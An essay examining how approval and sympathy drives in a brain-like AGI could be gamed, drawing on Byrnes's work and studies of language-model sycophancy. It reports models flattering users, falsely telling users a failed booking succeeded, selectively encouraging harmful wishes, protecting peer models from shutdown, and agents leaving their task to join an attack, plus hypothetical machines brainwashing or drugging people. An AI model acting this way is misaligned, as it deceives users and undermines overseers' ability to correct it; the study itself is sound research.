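One reader doubted that designers could separate a system's tendency to form alliances from its tendency to form enmities. He suspected that both have the same source, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to keep them apart. Byrnes suspects that different groups of neurons handle friends and enemies, which would make it easier to remove one tendency and keep the other. No one has yet found such neurons, so neither view has much evidence behind it.

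### Whose approval should count

The designers of a brain-like AGI could choose whom it admires, which parents can't do for their teenager. Byrnes suggests using a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, to recognise particular people on video. The reward function would then give weight to those people's approval. In 2022 he suggested something similar for recorded video. People would label the characters who deserved admiration, so that the machine would imitate those characters and not the others.

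This would keep the machine from drifting towards new idols as teenagers do, but the classifier enforces whichever idols the designers choose. A government, for example, could make its own officials the idols.

Even a well-chosen person approves of many things, and the machine could seek approval through any of them. Suppose the designers choose Hugh, who values honesty but also enjoys flattery. They can make the machine want Hugh's approval, but they have much less control over whether it seeks that approval by being honest or by flattering him.

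### Two routes to honesty

Byrnes describes two ways a machine might come to take pride in being honest. He sees them as the ends of a spectrum, and a person can take both at once.

In one, which he calls person-first, the machine admires Hugh, who admires honesty. When the machine admits a mistake, Hugh is pleased, and the machine finds that rewarding. In time it takes pride in being honest even when Hugh isn't there.

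But Hugh can only reward what looks honest to him. Suppose, for illustration, that he praises 100 answers that all sound honest, but only 80 of them are. Sounding honest came before praise more often than honesty did, so a learner looking for what earns praise will settle on sounding honest. Byrnes expects this result, and he fears that a machine raised this way would have an ordinary drive for status and would happily lie to win approval.

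Byrnes doubts that the machine would learn real honesty before it discovered deception. Designers might hope for that order because they could then stop some of its learning in between. But how an answer comes across affects the listener's next reaction, so a system that is always predicting what will happen next should pick up the appearance of honesty sooner than real honesty.

In what he calls the desire-first route, the machine starts with a liking that has nothing to do with people, like the child who loved the Disney films for themselves. It dislikes confusion and delights in understanding, so it comes to admire someone who explains things clearly and admits what she doesn't know. It then takes pride in being clear and honest itself.

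Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may have the same effect. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the final enemy in a video game. The adult says, truthfully, that he doesn't care whether the boy wins. He watches anyway and repeats that he doesn't care, and the boy thanks him, beaming. The boy still seems to feel that the adult shares his excitement. Byrnes used to think this came from a false belief that other people like what we like. He now leans towards a kind of cross-talk between thoughts, in which the boy's own excitement affects his sense of what the other person feels. The difference matters for a machine because an intelligent one would soon correct a false belief, while cross-talk might last. Byrnes is still quite unsure about the details.

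He prefers the desire-first route because the pride would rest on something the machine enjoys for its own sake, not only on what pleases Hugh. He wants an AGI that works out what is true about the dangers of advanced AI and tells people even when they don't want to hear it. A machine that mainly wanted approval would be bad at this. He would still include approval from real people, because the machine has to share its findings with them and because wanting their approval can encourage it to respect their wishes.

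Byrnes's case is weakest at the step from understanding to honesty. He acknowledges that any capable machine will want to avoid confusion, because confusion gets in the way of its other goals. That does not make the machine honest, since a spy also wants to know the truth but takes no pride in telling it to everyone. The argument therefore depends on the social half of the route, and the main evidence for it is Byrnes's account of how he became so scrupulous himself. He admits that he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

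The desire-first route is also hard to combine with the classifier. The route works partly because the machine comes to admire new people who share its tastes, and a classifier that fixes whose approval counts would prevent that. The designers would have to choose people who already loved clarity, or let the machine choose some of the people it admires.

Compassion might develop in the same way. Children learn that they enjoy being around people who are kind to them, and Byrnes thinks this can turn into pride in being kind. This may work less well for a machine that never needed comforting, because it would have less reason to value kindness in others.

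Byrnes says that if he knew a lot about algorithms and nothing about people, he would never propose such a roundabout way to make a machine honest. He finds this partly terrifying, because a convoluted arrangement may break in new circumstances, and partly encouraging, because if studying people turned up one idea that nobody would otherwise have had, there may be simpler ones to find. He thinks there ought to be another route, available only for machines, in which programmers use interpretability to intervene directly, but he has not worked out what it would look like.

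### Why a loving family is not enough

Many people have suggested the simpler plan of raising the machine as we raise children. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argued that programmers could hardly write in all the knowledge even a child needs, so an AGI would probably start with little knowledge and learn in a suitable environment, as Turing had proposed. A Manila Bulletin columnist complained in *Raise a child, not a god* (2025) that companies build "adult" AIs from huge amounts of text and are then shocked when they bluff. The columnist wrote that children learn by trying, making mistakes and being steered.

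In 2022 Byrnes argued that a machine needs both suitable drives and suitable experience to end up with good values, because upbringing alone would not be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with as much love and patience as any child gets, and in some cases someone has lost a limb. A loving upbringing has no effect at all on a rock. Since the love is the same in every case, the different results must come from what is being raised.

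Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* supports this with the example of creole languages. When children grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages with little grammar, they turn it into a language with a full grammar. Linguists dispute how much of that grammar comes from the children, but if Yudkowsky is right, even a child who seems to be absorbing her surroundings is adding something of her own. He also imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would grow up to make paperclips even if loving parents raised it with care.

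*Nature less than nurture for AIs* takes the opposite view, and Byrnes raised his rock example in the comments. The essay's author replied that he was talking about an AI, not a rock. Byrnes then asked what it would mean to raise a language model in a family. He said a system can't learn from its surroundings until someone specifies how to turn events into rewards or errors. The author suggested training the model to predict what it observes and also letting it act. He agreed that programmers have to put something in, but thought they wouldn't need to put in much.

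That may be true of a language model, which can pick up human habits by predicting human text, but it is less convincing for a brain-like AGI. If such a machine were rewarded only for winning at chess, it could live with a kind family for ten years and learn to predict them very well, but their kindness would still matter to it only when it affected the chess.

Byrnes also argued that the effects of a machine's childhood would fade. A mouse learns to like the smell of cheese because eating usually follows. If the smell stops leading to food, the mouse soon loses interest, whatever it learned when it was young. Children often behave as their parents wish while they live at home, then move to a distant city and adopt habits that suit them better there. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its teachers. Its behaviour would eventually depend mainly on its reward function and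 on which actions led to reward in the world, so Byrnes advised designers, as a first approximation, to mostly forget about its childhood.

He then qualifies this by noting that people who grow up in very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and that the children in Romania's institutions show how much extreme deprivation can matter. Perhaps everyone would settle into whatever way of life suited them best if they had unlimited time, but nobody does. An AGI might do something irreversible while still under the influence of its early training, or edit its own code to make its childhood desires permanent.

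### A family for a machine that already has the drives

David Jilk makes a more careful version of the proposal. *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* argues that an AGI should resemble the brain throughout, and that people should rear it much like a child in a caring environment. In earlier work, Jilk and his colleagues wanted designers to give the machine basic social drives first. Byrnes thinks raising a machine like that in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts it would be necessary or practical.

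His main practical worry is speed. Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were ten thousand times worse than the brain at making many parts work at once, the machine could still run a thousand times faster than a person. It could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but people can't talk any faster. If the machine needed 5,000 hours of conversation, that would take about seven months without a break. A company that skipped the conversation could finish long before a more careful rival.

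Ten copies of the machine could talk to ten people at once, and the programmers could then merge what the copies had learned. That would cut the time from seven months to three weeks, though Byrnes suspects the machine would learn a little less than from the same conversations held one after another.

Byrnes would rather rely mostly on video, which the machine can watch at high speed. He thinks Westerners overrate direct teaching, and cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that in most cultures adults rarely teach children deliberately, and do so mainly to manage their behaviour. Children learn most skills by watching and then practising on their own. But this argument works better for skills than for the wish to be approved of. Byrnes himself says the machine can get Approval Reward only from someone who is reacting to it, so some slow conversation seems unavoidable.

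### Why the same drives might turn out differently

Even if programmers copied the human social drives perfectly, the machine might not turn out like a person. A machine without a body is never hungry or cold, so its teachers could not win it over with food or warmth and would have to find another way.

Speed would also change what an upbringing feels like. To a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, a frown one second after a lie would seem to come about 17 minutes later. By then the machine may have had thousands of other thoughts, which would make it harder to connect the frown with the lie. Its designers could slow it down during lessons, but they would lose the time they had hoped to save.

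A child also grows up among other children, who quarrel with her and get told off for the same things. The machine's only equals might be its own copies. If they cared about one another's approval, they could develop norms that no person had taught them. Copying would also spread mistakes, since every copy made after a bad lesson would inherit it. Code is also easier to edit than a brain, so the machine or its owners could change its drives. Byrnes expects competition to push companies towards replacing generous machines with more ruthless ones.

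A machine might also be far more intelligent than any person. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers a thoroughly good person, with the physicist William Shockley, who was also brilliant but promoted racist theories. He would not trust any pattern found among people to hold for a machine with ten times as many neurons.

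Because the machine won't be like a person in every respect, its designers can't predict its behaviour just by looking at people. They need to understand how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings. Byrnes compares this missing knowledge to a whole textbook that nobody has written. To help supply it, he plans to study how differences in the strength of people's drives lead to differences in personality.

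One advantage of machines is that programmers could raise the same machine a hundred times with one drive slightly stronger each time, which nobody can do with a child. This would be especially practical if each childhood took only a week.

### Leaving out the urge to resist

The differences between a machine and a child could also make the machine easier to raise. Human children test their parents' limits, sulk when they feel slighted, and often reject their parents' advice as teenagers. Yudkowsky thinks people evolved these reactions over a very long time living in groups, and that a machine would have them only if someone wrote them in. He would "just have the AI ask" where the limits are, and sees no reason to build a naughty one that finds out by crossing them.

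A reader objected that programs often do things nobody wrote into them. Another defended Yudkowsky, saying he had denied only that human-like resentment would appear by itself. That seems right about resentment, and it gives designers an advantage over parents. A machine could accept correction without feeling humiliated, and its teachers would not have to spend years countering the influence of its friends.

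But a child can resist her parents without a rebellious drive. A girl whose father has told her to stay in may climb out of the window only because she wants to see her friends. A brain-like AGI makes plans to get what it wants, so even if it were built without teenage angst, it would have the same kind of reason to get around a teacher who stood in its way.

Some resistance is also useful, because it lets a child who is attached to cruel parents learn to refuse them. If designers left out everything that makes a child question her teachers, the machine would be easier for both good and bad teachers to raise.

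## How an approval drive can be gamed

Gaming a drive means getting its reward without the outcome the designers wanted the drive to track, or exploiting another agent's drive in that way. Even a machine that never resisted its teachers could fool them into giving it praise it had not earned, like the five-year-old who exaggerated how many stickers she gave away. People can also exploit the machine's wish for approval to make it do what they want, as teenagers do when they dare a friend to steal.

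### Rewarding a smile

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early proposal of this kind in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate emotions, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person, as a mother values each of her children. He also suggested rewarding the machine when people wanted its company, which comes close to a wish for approval.

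In a May 2003 mailing-list message, which Hibbard quoted in his reply, Yudkowsky objected that a drug could produce the right expressions, and so could quintillions of tiny mannequins. The AI would seem to work, he argued, until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. By 2006 he was asking whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email that June, he added that he had already revised the plan. In his 2004 version, the part that recognised happiness would keep learning, using people's agreement to judge when it was right.

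Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories* (2008) that training pictures can fail to show which concept the engineers meant. If they train the recogniser on pictures of smiles, with frowns, cats, boats and cars as counterexamples, both "a happy person's smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit. The AI may work out later what the engineers meant, but if its reward depends on the other concept, it has no reason to switch. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect recogniser would not be enough, because the AI could force real faces into permanent smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so they would notice nothing wrong.

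Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceded a different mistake. The AI would earn more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He thought this made the argument about smiley faces moot.

The tiny pictures are the weaker part of Yudkowsky's case, since engineers can train a recogniser to reject pictures. Stopping the machine from changing people is harder, because the recogniser's output would then be correct. Byrnes's circuit has the same weakness. It responds to the machine's belief that someone is pleased, so a drawing of a smile would not trigger it. But if the machine altered a person to admire the machine, that person really would be pleased, and the circuit would respond.

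### Ways to win unearned approval

A machine that wanted approval would also have less drastic options, and people use most of them. In the simplified formula for Byrnes's circuit, r = g · f · a · p, changing any of the four quantities changes the reward.

The easiest quantity to change is p, how pleased the other person seems. An employee can raise it by praising his boss's bad plan. AI researchers call it sycophancy when a language model flatters people or tells them what they want to hear.

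Seeming honest raises p too, and Byrnes expects a machine to learn this before it learns to be honest. Similarly, a girl who has broken her brother's truck may learn that looking sorry brings forgiveness, whether or not she is sorry.

Powerful people can choose an admiring audience, and Byrnes thinks the wish for approval pushes them to do so. The people around them want approval too, and may start to flatter someone so important even if they were frank before. Byrnes considers himself frank, but he felt the urge to flatter when he met famous people he admired. A machine with the same wish and millions of users could spend its time on those easiest to please. If its designers fixed whose approval counted, it could still favour the least critical people on their list.

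The machine could also stop the criticism from hurting without changing it. It could ignore the critic (which lowers g), decide that his opinion hardly matters (which lowers a), or come to see him as an enemy (which makes f negative), so that his displeasure becomes rewarding. Adults do similar things. A man whose friends dislike his hobby may stop mentioning it or find new friends, and a politician may treat every critical reporter as an enemy.

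Keeping f above zero, as Byrnes suggests, would rule out only the enjoyment. If f could still fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the machine could escape almost nine-tenths of the punishment by no longer regarding a critic as much of a friend.

The last route is to change people until they approve, as cult leaders do with their followers. Byrnes imagines a very powerful AI that wants admiration. It might brainwash people into adoring it, then modify their brains so they could feel more adulation than any human can now.

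### Immediate and eventual approval

Which route pays best depends partly on when the machine collects its reward. Suppose a woman asks it whether to put her savings into her brother's restaurant, which will probably fail. With invented scores from 0 to 10, her approval of the machine might be:

| What the machine does | Her approval today | Her approval in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her it is a great idea | 9 | 2 |
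| Tells her the restaurant will probably fail | 4 | 8 |
| Works on her until she admires whatever it does | 5 | 10 |

If the machine is rewarded for her approval today, it will flatter her, because her disappointment comes too late to reduce its reward. If it is rewarded for her approval in a year, honesty beats flattery by 8 to 2, but a machine able to change her would get even more approval by doing so. Byrnes says in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that rewarding immediate approval leads to sycophancy and rewarding eventual approval leads to brainwashing. He considers the second worse, because a machine pursuing lasting approval also has a reason to take control of the world.

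A weak machine could not carry out the third plan, so a reward for eventual approval might work well in early tests and fail as the machine became more capable. A brain-like AGI could have both problems, because each smile would reward it immediately and it could plan for years of future smiles.

### What language models have learned

Nobody can yet test a brain-like AGI, but developers already train language models partly on people's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

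The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

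OpenAI's routine tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, which the model had learned to win.

In an older experiment that isolated the effect of ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small language model that had already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and gave low ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.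 In another, users talked to the model as if to a therapist and gave it high ratings for supporting harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, so it learned to do that.

The team then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy were the same as before the training.

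The researchers also used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk users out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

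The team designed the simulated users to reward the wrong things, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would do so. It does show that a few such people may be enough. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. Williams and colleagues therefore tested flattery and short-term deception more than the slow reshaping of people that a reward for eventual approval might encourage.

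Newer evidence suggests that much sycophancy has another source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. One test, SycEval, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user pushed back. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinions. The third, ELEPHANT, measured how far it protected a user's self-image, for example by reassuring people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Averaged over the three models, the rates were:

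| Stage of training | Gave up a correct answer | Sided with the user's opinion | Protected the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 68% | 72% | 47% |
| After imitating example answers | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| After training on people's preferences | 52% | 89% | 79% |
| Final model | 52% | 93% | 78% |

The models were already very sycophantic before they were trained on human preferences. That training raised the rate of sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later rise, from 82% to 94% in one model's tendency to side with users' opinions, followed reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is not designed to win approval.

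Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most all consisted of example answers for the model to imitate. They concluded that developers' choice of examples may matter more than users' preferences.

A language model can therefore flatter people by imitation, without wanting anyone's approval. This does not contradict OpenAI's account, since the three models learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, not from the ratings of people they were talking to. Some of the example answers may also have come from older models that developers had trained to please people. The experiment by Williams and colleagues is more relevant to a brain-like AGI, because the model's reward was approval and its behaviour changed to get more of it.

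Different sycophancy tests can also give opposite results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that, among the same models, Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. A model may defend its answers poorly and still be fairly blunt about a user's behaviour. Agreeing with a user is also not a fault when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore marks whether each user's claim is valid before judging whether a model should have agreed.

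Still, sycophancy persists. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found both agreement and flattery, on average, in conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o across 30 tasks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also describes an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that talking to sycophantic models makes people less inclined to treat others well and more dependent on the models. If so, even a machine that flatters people only to get the next thumbs-up can change them in ways that bring it more approval later.

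### When people game the machine

SycEval also shows how people could exploit a machine that yields too easily. Its simulated users first contradicted the model, then claimed expertise, gave reasons and finally cited sources. The final models in the 2026 comparison abandoned correct answers about half the time. Whether or not a wish to please caused this, someone who wanted a wrong answer could often get it just by continuing to object.

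A machine that keeps learning from approval would have a more lasting weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that some users may rate a model strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. If the model also remembers individual users, one person could train it to behave badly only with him, and tests with other people might never reveal it. A con man does much the same when he befriends someone lonely, praises her, and then withholds praise until she lends him money.

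If designers made only Hugh's approval count, strangers could no longer do this. But Hugh still could, and so might anyone who could fake a convincing video of him. The designers could instead weaken the wish for approval in general, but then the machine's teachers would have less influence over it too.

### An audience that nobody can fool

Byrnes thinks a wish for approval need not lead to manipulation. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), he starts from a simpler problem described by another alignment researcher, Abram Demski. An AI that pursues a high score may rewrite the program that scores it. But if it judges every plan with its current scoring program, it will leave that program alone, because the plan to rewrite it gets a low score.

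Approval might work in the same way. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, had proposed AIs that do only what their human supervisors would approve of. Such an AI would judge each of its plans by what the woman with the savings would think of it today. She might give a score of 0 to the plan to make her admire the AI, no matter how happy she would be with the result in a year.

An AI couldn't ask the person whose approval it wants about every plan, because there would be too many. Byrnes estimates that even one human considers millions of plans a year. The AI would have to imagine the person's reaction instead, and Byrnes believes human pride already works this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and is confident that he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled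 by it. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex drops it unless another motive is stronger.

The imagined person does not have to be alive or even real. Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. Wanting to deserve a cartoon character's approval gives them no reason to try to brainwash it, because they can't.

*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* contrasts Approval Reward with a reward button. Byrnes expects that if a programmer secretly pressed the button whenever she noticed a robot following the rules, the robot would learn a "desire to be noticed following the rules", because the reward would depend on what she saw. In his account, Approval Reward also responds to what someone is thinking, so a dishonest plan can feel bad before anybody else knows about it.

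This is a good reply to the claim that a wish for approval always ends in manipulation. Some people refuse to deceive others even when they are sure they would get away with it, and Byrnes needs only a few of them to show that a brain can work this way. But he accepts that Approval Reward also makes people want actual praise, so a machine would have both motives, and either could be stronger. Some of what looks like pride may also be fear of getting caught.

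People can also game an imagined audience. Byrnes mentions fans who write stories in which their favourite character compliments them, though he thinks this is rare. It is probably more common for someone tempted to do wrong to imagine an admired person who would understand. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they let a model write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified encouraging users' harmful wishes by saying that this was good for them.

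One commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is good, since a fictional hero cannot object. Byrnes replied that he was trying to understand how pride works, not offering a plan for building an AGI. Regular conversations with the real Hugh might correct the imagined one, but then the machine would again have a reason to influence what Hugh said. Neither Hugh nor an accurate imitation of him could judge a plan that Hugh did not understand.

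Even if the machine imagined its audience accurately, that audience might like flattery. Byrnes points out that most people do not think it kind or helpful to keep arguing after someone has offered to agree to disagree. A machine that took pride in being helpful in the usual sense might warn the woman once about investing her savings in her brother's restaurant, see that she was upset, and drop the subject. Byrnes would rather it took pride in continuing to argue when it thought she was making an important mistake.

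## How an empathy drive can be gamed

If the machine also shared the woman's feelings, it would have another reason to drop the subject, because upsetting her would be unpleasant for the machine too. If the restaurant failed a year later, the machine could avoid sharing her distress by never asking how it went.

Any drive that punishes an agent for perceiving suffering also gives the agent a reason to stop perceiving it. A toddler in personal distress may turn away from a crying child. Adults avoid noticing suffering in subtler ways, and a machine that plans could find those ways too.

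### Ways not to notice

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. Each can happen by accident, but he thinks people also slip into them because doing so brings relief. Suppose a nurse finds a patient's pain hard to bear, and a machine with the same drive manages her ward. They might do the following:

| Why the signal fails | The nurse | The machine |
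|---|---|---|
| Not paying attention | Walks past his room | Stops reading patients' messages |
| Not seeing him as a person | Thinks of him as a broken hip | Treats him as a row of figures |
| Seeing him as an enemy | Decides he is rude and deserves it | Regards patients who complain as opponents |
| Seeing him as unimportant | Saves her concern for patients with influence | Hardly reacts to people who cannot affect it |
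| Believing he is fine | Tells herself he is exaggerating | Relies on yesterday's pain score |

Leaving enmity out of the machine would block only one of these ways to game the drive. Rewarding it for paying attention to people would help with another, but a machine can pay close attention to someone and still persuade itself that he is fine.

Experiments suggest that people often avoid sharing others' feelings when they have the choice. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues had people choose between two decks of cards. One deck required them to share the feelings of a person in a photograph, and the other to describe the person's appearance. Pacific Standard's *Empathy Is Too Much Work for Many of Us* reports that in 11 studies with 1,204 people, participants tended to avoid empathy even when the feelings were pleasant.

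Moche, Noryd and colleagues gave a similar task to 296 Americans in *To empathize with a group or an individual?* (2025). Participants chose to share feelings in 34% of trials when the photograph showed one person, but in 53% when it showed a group. They rated sharing a single person's feelings as harder work than describing the person (3.56 against 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5) and as slightly more distressing. The groups' faces showed more varied emotions, which may have made their feelings easier to guess.

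The people shown on their own in that study had neutral expressions, so participants who avoided empathy were not trying to escape anyone's pain. Effort may not be the full explanation either. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* found no link between how hard or unpleasant people found empathy and how often they chose it. The nurse's situation is closer to research described in *Empathy at the Gates*, in which people avoided empathy when helping would have demanded too much of them.

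### What approval adds

Some invented numbers show how this could work in a machine. Suppose the machine sees a friend in trouble. Either helping him or looking away would stop the bad feeling, so what matters is what else each brings. Helping costs the machine 0.3 in effort and brings 0.2 because it shares his relief. Looking away costs 0.02. If the machine also wants approval, helping may bring another 0.2:

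| What the machine does | Effort | Shared relief | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks away | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Helps, with no wish for approval | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Helps, and wins approval | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Helps, and only imagines approval | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.025 | −0.075 |

A machine with only a sympathy drive looks away from suffering. Adding an approval drive makes helping the better choice as long as approval is worth more than 0.08, which is one reason to build the two drives together. Byrnes says the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is that they enjoy picturing themselves as someone others would admire for their compassion. Anxiety also makes some worries hard to put aside, and people have other social drives, such as love.

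The last row of the table shows a less encouraging case, where imagined approval is an eighth as strong as real approval. This is the same ratio as in the earlier example of a child alone with a forbidden toy. At that strength, the machine would help when others are watching but look away in private.

An audience can also reward the wrong behavior. Byrnes discusses the tendency to blame anyone who gets involved with a problem and does not completely solve it, even if she made it better, which a blogger called Jai jokingly named the Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics. Byrnes thinks this happens because we learn to judge people by whether they seem overwhelmed by the wish to help when they meet someone who is suffering. A person who never meets the sufferer gives us nothing to judge, so she escapes blame, while someone who fails to help but sobs about it on television gets credit for caring.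 A machine that wanted approval might therefore avoid people in trouble, or learn to fake concern convincingly.

### Sympathy for things that may feel nothing

The drive can also respond when nobody is suffering. Byrnes's silly example is someone who spends money on the welfare of teddy bears. He thinks a real example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and tried to help it. Byrnes takes no position on whether insects feel anything, but says that if they don't, people who campaign for their welfare are wasting their effort.

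In theory, people should also imagine feelings in objects that would seem happy, so that they can share the joy. Byrnes can hardly think of anyone who does this. He thinks anxiety more often leads people to believe that something is suffering. For example, someone who can't stop worrying that insects may be suffering on a huge scale may come up with a story that justifies the worry, whether or not it is true.

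Companies can profit from such mistakes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) had an AI play a user saying goodbye on several companion apps, and sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one type, the chatbot implied that the user was hurting it by leaving. A lonely person who believes this may keep chatting out of kindness.

But it is hard to say which cases are mistakes. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether language models could have feelings or interests, and that there is no clear evidence either way. Designers could tune a machine to care only about people, which would stop it from sympathizing with chatbots that feel nothing. If some chatbots do feel something, those designers would have given the machine the same indifference towards them that slave owners had towards slaves.

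### Would a machine count people as its own kind?

If designers gave a machine detectors for things that resembled itself, it might sympathise mainly with other machines. Even detectors for people would determine only its initial sympathies, which could later change. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that someone who thinks of bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because her friends do. People can also stop caring. They keep deciding, mostly without noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut him out, and they tend to choose whichever feels better.

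A machine that worked mostly with other machines might drift in the same way. Today's language models were not built with Byrnes's drives, but some already treat other models differently depending on which model they seem to be. In one test by Cassel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 could give resources to another AI agent. The agent's label affected how often it did so, but the underlying model made no clear difference. Claude gave resources 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 carried a Claude label, and 15% of the time when another Claude carried a GPT label.

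Claude also raised more concerns about experiments on larger models. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between a model's size and how much concern Claude voiced was 0.86, and adding the model's capability did not improve the prediction. Nobody knows whether size is a reasonable guide to which models could have feelings.

An AI that favours other machines could be dangerous for people. Cassel and her co-authors cite an experiment in which all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down. They also describe a 2026 incident in which about 700 AI agents went outside their assigned task to join an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents joined out of a general inclination to help their peers, and some sacrificed their own scores to do it. It is unclear whether the agents cared about one another, since they may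 have thought of the whole group as themselves. However, in an earlier study of trust games, most language models sent less money to AI partners than to humans.

### Too much sympathy

A machine that noticed everyone's suffering and sympathized with the right beings could still do something terrible. Sympathy Reward makes it want people to feel good, which is different from wanting them to get what they want. When the woman's restaurant investment fails, the machine might find it easier to drug her so that she no longer minds than to help her rebuild her savings.

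People feel weak versions of this temptation. Byrnes mentions slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or forcing them into an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives only pleasant experiences. Doctors once gave lobotomies to unhappy patients. In Byrnes's account, sympathy tempts us to do such things, but the wish for approval usually outweighs it by making us respect other people's preferences and take pride in doing so.

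A very powerful machine with sympathy and nothing to restrain it might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Or it might kill us all and fill the universe with hedonium, a hypothetical material that feels as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes says this would not be the worst possible future, but he wants people who prefer an ordinary life to be able to keep it.

He imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about whether approval could restrain a machine like this. The pessimist fears that a machine forbidden to drug people would gradually shift society's norms until drugging them became acceptable. The optimist answers that a machine proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas one very capable machine could look ahead.

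The optimist then argues more generally that there should be a range of strengths at which sympathy does something useful without overriding every other motive. This range would lie between sympathy so strong that the machine pursues pleasure at any cost and sympathy so weak that it has no effect. The pessimist mostly accepts this, but points out that it is little help if nobody knows the right strength. Byrnes agrees that this is an open question.

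The argument also leaves open whether the setting would stay right as the machine became more capable. Suppose the machine multiplies any pleasure it creates by a strength, s. If it comforts the woman, she gains 1 unit of pleasure and the machine loses 0.2, so it comforts her only if s is above 0.2. If it drugs her, she gains 5 units and the machine loses 3 in approval and pride, so it refrains only if s is below 0.6. Any strength between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore leads the machine to comfort her and not drug her.

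Now suppose the machine invents a drug that gives her 50 units. It would refrain from using the drug only if s were below 0.06, but it still needs an s above 0.2 to comfort her, so no value of s works for both. The problem would go away if the machine's reluctance grew as fast as its power to create pleasure, but the optimist's argument doesn't guarantee that.

Programmers might try to fix certain values permanently, such as a rule against drugging people without their consent. This raises the same dilemma Byrnes describes about whether to freeze the machine's emotion detectors. Fixed values could prevent moral progress, and the rule might not cover a device that made people happy without drugs. But if the values could change, the programmers could not predict the machine's later goals.

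### Faked distress

People could use their feelings to control a machine that cares about them. Byrnes notes that a person can use displays of emotion to manipulate someone who cares about their well-being. The emotions may even be real. If a father gives his daughter sweets whenever she cries, she has a reason to work herself up until she really is upset, and a perfect lie detector would not help him because she isn't lying.

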